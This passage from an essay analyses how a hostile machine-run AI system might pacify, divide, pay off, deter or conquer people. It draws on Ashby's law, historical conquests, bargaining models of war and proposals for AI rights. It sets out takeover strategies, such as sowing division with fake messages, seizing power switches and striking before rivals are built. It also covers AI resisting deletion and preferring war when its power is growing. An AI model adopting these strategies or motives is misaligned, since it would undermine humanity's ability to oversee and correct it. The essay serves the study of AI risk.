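A system could try to pacify people by talking to them repeatedly. Giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people one 14-minute conversation a day would require about 80 million simultaneous conversations, well below Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies. Nobody knows whether the effects would build up or whether people would get bored and stop reading.

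The people in the study had volunteered for paid surveys, and they were discussing policies, not whether to accept the loss of their livelihood or freedom. Many people would refuse to talk to a system they thought was their enemy. A participant in a discussion on Understanding AI argued that an AI "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anybody in person, a huge disadvantage because people listen to those they trust. The study did not test this, because its human persuaders were also strangers. But an AI that had helped someone with their work and health for ten years would no longer be a stranger.

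Pacifying a population also means dealing with people who remain unconvinced. If a system won over 99 per cent of humanity, 82 million people would still oppose it. The danger they posed to the system would depend on whether their neighbours reported them and whether they included the engineers at a few power stations.

The system may not need to persuade people to support it, since resistance also fails when people do not act together. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring crowds together, even posts that supported the government. In 2017 they estimated that people working for the government wrote about 448 million fake social media posts a year. These posts mostly avoided arguments and changed the subject.

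AI could do this kind of work cheaply, in private messages as well as in public. It could tell farmers that people in the cities were hoarding food, and tell people in the cities that the farmers were. Dividing people is easier for a system than persuading them, because two groups can believe opposite things and both leave the system alone.

### Paying people to go along

A rich enough system could pay people not to resist. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. The monarchy survived, but the handouts did not stop protests. In November protesters stormed the parliament building over corruption, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

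The burden of paying people not to resist would depend mostly on how much the machines produced. Paying everyone in the world $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world economy now produces. If a machine-run economy were ten times as large, the same payments would take less than 3 per cent of its output. That would be a very cheap way to avoid a war, and it would greatly improve the lives of the poorest people.

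Some people would take the money and resist anyway, and others care more about religion, land or self-government than about income. But the payments would give everyone else something to lose. A system that could stop the payments would have power over people who depended on them, and it would be hard to tell whether those people consented or were afraid to object.

### Ashby's law

People might still hope to think of something the system had not prepared for. The *law of requisite variety*, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), seems to support this hope. It holds that a controller can maintain a desired state only if it has enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces.

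Suppose different disturbances always lead to different results when the response is the same. A controller with *R* responses to *D* possible disturbances then can't reduce the number of possible results below *D* divided by *R*. To get the same result every time, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

Rock, paper, scissors is a small example. If people move first and the system sees their move before it answers, it can win every round as long as it can play all three moves. If it can play only rock and paper, it can still beat rock and scissors, but it can only draw against paper at best. Three possible moves divided by two possible answers is one and a half, so there have to be at least two different results, in this case a win and a draw.

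People keep inventing moves. If they found a fourth move that none of the system's answers could beat, the system could not win every round until it found a new answer. On this view, eight billion inventive people could produce a nearly endless variety of disturbances, and no list of prepared responses could cover them all.

But a controller can also win by reducing the number of moves people can make. If the system that has only rock and paper can stop people from playing paper, it will win every round again without learning anything new. Similarly, prison guards don't need an answer to everything an inventive prisoner might do with a car, a phone and a set of tools, because the prisoner doesn't have them.

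A single response may also deal with many disturbances, in which case Ashby's limit no longer applies. A thick steel door, for example, stops a hammer, a crowbar and an angry crowd. A system can also tolerate any disturbance that doesn't affect its goals. If its only goal is to keep its power stations running, it can let people say what they like about it.

Ashby's law also applies to people trying to control a machine-run system. They need a response to each of its moves, and a system with hundreds of millions of copies might invent moves faster than people could. The side that can do more different things therefore has the advantage, and this depends partly on adaptability but perhaps more on access to tools, energy and communications.

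### Draining the marshes

Changing people's surroundings can take away many of their options at once. After an uprising against Saddam Hussein failed in 1991, rebels hid in the marshes of southern Iraq, where the reeds were taller than a person and tanks could not follow. The government built dykes and canals to divert the rivers that fed the marshes. In about ten years it dried out roughly 90 per cent of the marshland, and most of the inhabitants left. They had lived for generations by fishing and keeping buffalo, which they could hardly do in a desert.

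To drain the Iraqi marshes where rebels were hiding, Saddam Hussein's government needed control of the rivers and years in which nobody stopped the work. It did not have to outwit the rebels. After the 2003 invasion removed Saddam, local people broke the dykes and water returned to a large part of the area.

A machine-run system could control the water, electricity and food of whole cities, and might threaten to cut off a district that rebelled. Such threats do not always work. Leningrad held out against a German siege for almost 900 days, though hundreds of thousands of its inhabitants starved. However, it had an army defending it, and some supplies still got through.

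Critch and Krueger argue more generally that people can survive in only a small share of the states that the Earth could be in. If something powerful transformed the planet without regard for people, the result would probably kill them. Machines can work in much hotter, drier and more poisonous conditions, and less oxygen would slow their rusting.

This could happen without any intention to harm people. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If a machine-run industry powered by nuclear reactors doubled that figure six times, its waste heat alone would warm the Earth about as strongly as the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far. At one doubling every two years, this would take twelve years. Several more doublings would threaten the habitability of much of the planet.

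Clothing, air conditioning and stored water let people live in places that would otherwise kill them, so people are less fragile than the argument may suggest. But most of these protections need energy and spare parts. Heating the whole planet would probably take years, and the system would have to keep people from interfering throughout.

### Cortés and his allies

People who expect machines to win sometimes point out that small forces have conquered large populations. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was in ruins. They argue that if steel, guns and horses made that possible, a superintelligence could conquer everyone.

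This account leaves out Cortés's local allies, who made up most of his force. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him at first and then joined him. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them, despite their guns. When Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, perhaps more than 100,000.

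Smallpox also reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before the siege. It killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and left many of the survivors too weak to work or fight. The Spaniards had not planned this and did not understand it. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. He had arrived just after a civil war that many historians think an epidemic helped cause.

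So these conquests suggest that a small group can beat a large population if the population is divided and already weakened by something else, but they are poor evidence that superior technology alone is enough. This is still worrying, because a machine-run system would probably have many human allies, including its owners, its employees and governments that profited from it. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons for joining Cortés, but they did not expect the three centuries of Spanish rule that followed.

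One reader of Understanding AI raised a different problem with the analogy. Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They arrived with weapons that their societies had taken centuries to develop, and a shipload of Europeans without tools would have needed decades to make a gun. The conquests are therefore little evidence of what intelligence can do without existing tools and industry. They more closely resemble the case of a system that already owns factories.

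The Mapuche of southern Chile are the best historical case for the adaptability claim. They had no capital or emperor for the Spaniards to capture. They learned to breed and ride the horses the Spaniards had brought, changed their tactics to deal with cavalry, and in 1598 killed the Spanish governor in an ambush. Over the next few years they destroyed, or forced the Spaniards to abandon, all seven Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. Most of their territory stayed independent until the second half of the nineteenth century, when the Chilean army arrived with repeating rifles, railways and the telegraph.

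Anyone could learn to ride a captured horse, but a captured drone or data centre might be much harder to use and might report its position to its former owner. The Mapuche also kept their independence for more than 250 years after the ambush, but their opponent was a distant empire that had little to gain from their land and improved its weapons slowly.

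## Whether being a threat protects people or endangers them

Being a threat can protect people or provoke an attack on them. In 1641, after almost a century of war, Spanish officials met Mapuche leaders at Quilín and accepted the Biobío River as the border between them, because the Mapuche had shown how much harm they could do. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, because Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons.

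People's ability to harm a machine-run system could protect or endanger them. The system might leave them alone or offer them a deal, or it might disarm or kill them before they could act.

### Deterrence and the rival AI

A threat deters an attack if the attacker expects to lose more by attacking than by holding back. This requires that some of the means of retaliation survive the attack. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because an enemy can't find and destroy them all at once. If a country kept all its missiles at one known base, an enemy would have a reason to bomb the base early in a crisis.

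Much of what people could do to a machine-run system resembles the missiles at the known base. A plan to cut the power to data centres works only until the system controls the switches. This would give people a reason to use the plan early and the system a reason to take the switches before they do.

To protect people, the threat also has to depend on what the AI does. If people intend to shut an AI down however well it behaves, it gains nothing by behaving well.

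Many people who expect AI to turn on humanity think engineers would be a greater threat to it than soldiers. People who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the second might be the only thing able to defeat the first. On this argument, the system could have a reason to remove people even if they had no other way to damage it.

The raid on Iraq's reactor is a close historical parallel. Iraq was vulnerable because it had begun developing the means to build a powerful weapon but had not finished. North Korea was in a similar position in 1994, when American officials drew up plans to bomb its reactor at Yongbyon. But North Korea also had a lot of artillery within range of Seoul, and the casualties this could cause were a major reason the United States negotiated instead. The artillery helped protect North Korea while it developed a nuclear weapon, which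 it tested in 2006. People building a rival AI would likewise be safer if they could already hurt the system in some other way.

The system could prevent rival AI without killing everyone, by taking control of the advanced chips and the few factories that make them, but it would have to keep that control indefinitely. After Israel's 1981 raid on its nuclear reactor, Iraq secretly started a larger nuclear weapons programme, which international inspectors dismantled only after the Gulf War of 1991. A system that expected people to keep trying to build rivals might look for a permanent way to stop them, especially if it no longer needed their work.

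### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether this would also prevent war between people and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. He uses the *bargaining model of war*, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

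In the model, two sides want the same pot of resources. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed. Suppose people and AI each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot. Each side can then expect to get 40 per cent of the original pot, on average, by fighting (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). Any deal that gives people between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both sides than fighting.

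More generally, let *p* be people's chance of winning and *d* the fraction of the pot that war would destroy. Both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives people a share between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These figures differ by *d*, so the range of deals both sides would accept is wider when war would be more destructive.

In this model, being dangerous helps people. A better chance of winning raises the smallest share they would accept, and the ability to do a lot of damage makes a deal easier to reach. If people had only a 1 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the pot, both sides would still prefer a deal, but people would get at most 2 per cent. Goldstein leaves out AI systems vastly stronger than people for a similar reason. Such a system would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as people lose almost nothing by stepping on an anthill.

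### Disagreeing about who would win

Deals can fail if both sides are too confident. Suppose people and the AI each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake. Each side then expects to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original total by fighting. No peaceful split can give both sides 56 per cent, so they fight, although at least one of them is wrong about its chances.

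Goldstein thinks that mistakes of this kind are especially likely between people and AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of its chance of winning a war. People and AI have never fought a war before, and familiar weapons might not work, since germs don't infect computers. Developers also struggle to predict what their own systems will do, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

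Uncertainty alone does not rule out a deal, because both sides could be equally unsure and agree to a deal based on even odds. But Goldstein gives reasons why they might disagree about their chances. They may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people used to obedient AI may assume that they can't lose. If war would destroy 20 per cent of what the two sides are fighting over, people certain of victory would demand at least 80 per cent of it and an AI that thought its chances were even would demand at least 40 per cent, so no split could satisfy both.

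Both sides also have reasons to bluff, and telling the truth may not help. Suppose an AI finds a software flaw that would let it disable a country's power stations. If the AI demonstrates the flaw, engineers will fix it, but without a demonstration people may not believe the flaw exists. Likewise, a human plan to cut off data centres can deter an AI only if the AI knows about it, but an AI that knows the details can prepare for it.

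### Fighting while the odds are good

Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may have a *commitment problem*, in which they can't make a deal because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow more powerful as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement.

Suppose people have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only 10 per cent from the next period onwards. In each period, the two sides divide a pot worth 1. A war decides who gets the pot in every period, but reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The *discount factor* is 0.9, meaning a gain in the next period is worth nine-tenths as much as the same gain now.

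If people fight now, they can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in each period, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total after discounting.

If people keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first period. After that, the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period from a war, so it won't leave people more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.8 to people, and they do better to fight now.

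A lasting deal would be better than war for both people and the AI. War is worth 5 to people and 3 to the AI, whereas dividing every pot 60–40 would be worth 6 and 4. The AI might sincerely promise that split. But once it was stronger, it could demand 80 per cent, and people would do no better by fighting.

The outcome depends on how far and how quickly people's chances fall. If those chances fell only to 35 per cent, peace could be worth up to 5.05, slightly more than war. Fearon argued that rational opponents may be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually, so a sudden jump in AI ability is more dangerous than the same improvement spread over several years.

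The same reasoning can give an AI a motive to attack. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, but expects only a 10 per cent chance once people have installed better controls or finished building a rival. Fighting now is worth 5 to the AI, and waiting is worth at most 2.8. An AI that expected to grow stronger would prefer to wait, but it might still attack if it thought people were about to, because moving first might improve its chances.

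The example treats humanity as a single decision-maker, but people might not agree to fight until the odds had turned against them. This delay would be bad for them if war was their best option. However, an AI that knew how slowly people agree would have less reason to fear a sudden attack, and so less reason to strike first.

Some deals would shift the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would make an AI weaker, and being allowed to improve itself would make it stronger. Goldstein therefore thinks compromise on either would be unusually hard. He also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's civilians because both sides have civilians to lose, but an AI may have none, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

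His suggestions include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Limiting that growth would deal with the commitment problem most directly. But people would have to enforce the limit on companies and countries that could gain by breaking it, and an AI that wanted to become more powerful might see the limit as a reason to fight.

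### A superintelligence that needs zinc

The economist Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even an AI that cared nothing for people would often gain by not taking everything from them. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can either buy from people or steal. He considers four cases. In the first, people can still punish the AI, and in the later ones their position is weaker.

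In the first case, the threat of punishment, such as a fine or a limit on its electricity, restrains the AI. It will buy the zinc rather than steal it if it expects people to punish it for stealing, which they will do only if punishing it would be less bad for them than putting up with the theft. The AI might therefore get away with many small thefts.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas and people can move some of their production there. The AI holds back because it would lose future income if people left. Suppose that taking everything would bring it 10 this year and 2 in each later year, while taking a moderate amount would bring it 6 every year. It will take the moderate amount if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. This protection would disappear if the AIs agreed not to compete.

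In the third case, a single AI dominates and people have nowhere else to go. The AI still has a reason to tax people rather than take everything they make, because if it took everything, they would stop making much for it to tax later. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A bandit who is passing through takes everything, but one who settles down and rules the area leaves people enough to keep working.

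An AI that could run for centuries might be very patient. Some safety researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs should have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a powerful AI that didn't care about next year would have no reason to leave anything for later.

In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no lasting stake in them. It is still restrained, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. If people make only enough for themselves, the AI has to pay in advance to get more. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and will otherwise leave people alone. Thompson adapts this case from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

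Thompson describes people as worse off in the fourth case than in the third, but his model implies that they are better off if the AI is patient enough to trade, because it then pays for the zinc instead of taxing it. The difference is that people can refuse to produce in the fourth case, while he gives them no choices in the third. An AI strong enough to tax everyone might also be able to force them to work. Thompson accepts that it could enslave people, but thinks a patient owner would give them food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive.

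People's ability to harm the AI protects them only in the first case. In the other three, people are useful to the AI, and the model leaves out the possibility that they are also dangerous. Adding that possibility can reverse the result. Suppose the AI in the third case can again either take everything, which yields 10 this year and 2 a year afterwards, or tax people, which yields 6 a year. If its annual discount factor is 0.95, taxing is worth 6/(1 − 0.95) = 120 and taking everything is worth 48.

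Now suppose people who keep some of their wealth have a 10 per cent chance each year of building a rival that ends the AI's rule. The value of taxing them falls to 6/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 41. The AI now does better by taking everything, if that would leave them too poor to build a rival.

All four cases also assume that the AI wants something people produce. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect of its work, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and that they would have more reason to pay if the harm were greater. But having more reason to pay is little help to people who have nothing the AI wants.

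### Contracts with machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein, the philosopher who applied the bargaining model to AI, argue that the law may make conflict more likely. The law treats AI systems as property, so a company is free to delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's. An AI that expects this has little to lose by attacking, so the threat of further punishment won't deter it.

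They model the conflict as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. If people and AI leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. The exact numbers are illustrative.

One possible solution is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein argue that such a right would be fragile, because people would give something up by granting it and AI systems would expect them to take it back. The right might also be too small to matter. If attacking alone were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, people could not give AI systems enough to make obeying better than attacking and still benefit from controlling them.

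A contract not to attack would be useless too, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein instead want AI systems to be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a small deal like that, and both sides would gain from it.

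If each side gained 3 points per deal, each would have more than 5,000 points after 1,667 deals, so trading would be worth more than attacking. AI systems would also have property to lose, so fines could deter them.

This calculation counts distant gains as fully as immediate ones. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed. But with a discount factor of 0.9 per deal, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994. If the two sides make one deal a day, this means valuing next year's gains at about 80 per cent of this year's, which seems reasonable. With one deal a month, it means valuing them at more than 99 per cent. The proposal therefore works only if trade is frequent, or large compared with what an attacker could seize.

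Contracts also don't remove the danger that mistrust will lead to war. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 points instead of none. If lasting trade were worth 6,000 points to each side, each should trade only if it thought the other was at least as likely to trade as to attack.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict in recent times. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, both sides were human, and neither could suddenly become many times more capable than the other.

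The proposal also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value for longer than many people think, but they accept that their plan would fail if human work became worthless and AI systems had already bought the resources those systems wanted. If people saw this coming, they would again have a reason to fight while they could still win.

In another footnote, Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI if AI took over. It would make war worse for the AI, and so leave more room for a deal. But the AI would have a reason to disable the dead hand before attacking, and a false alarm could set it off.

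### Wolves and jellyfish

Some people think that even an AI with goals of its own would mostly cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because animals with conflicting interests often do the same. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves walk through their herds. The wolves could easily kill young monkeys but usually leave them alone, and they catch more rodents among the herds than elsewhere. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. People also avoid jellyfish and mostly ignore plankton.

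Supporters of this view accept that an AI could be far better at killing people than any animal is. But they argue that it would also be better at cooperating with people or avoiding them, so greater ability does not by itself make killing more likely.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers hostility from power alone. But the animal examples are weak evidence of how often an AI would be peaceful, because most pairs of species have little to fight over. Animals that got in people's way have often fared much worse. Wolves killed livestock, so people exterminated them in Britain and nearly everywhere in the United States outside Alaska. Being ignored can also be dangerous. People often wanted the land, even though they didn't hate most of the animals that disappeared. Wild mammals now make up only about 4 per cent of the weight of all mammals on Earth, and people and their livestock make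 up the rest.

A machine-run system might tolerate people who occasionally damaged a power line, or keep away from them. But keeping its distance would not protect it from people who were building a rival AI, because the rival could come after it.

Unlike wolves, people could offer to give up the ability that made them most dangerous, for example by letting the system inspect their data centres for signs of a rival. The system would then have less reason to attack them, but they would also have less protection if it did. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea's government has pointed to Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons.
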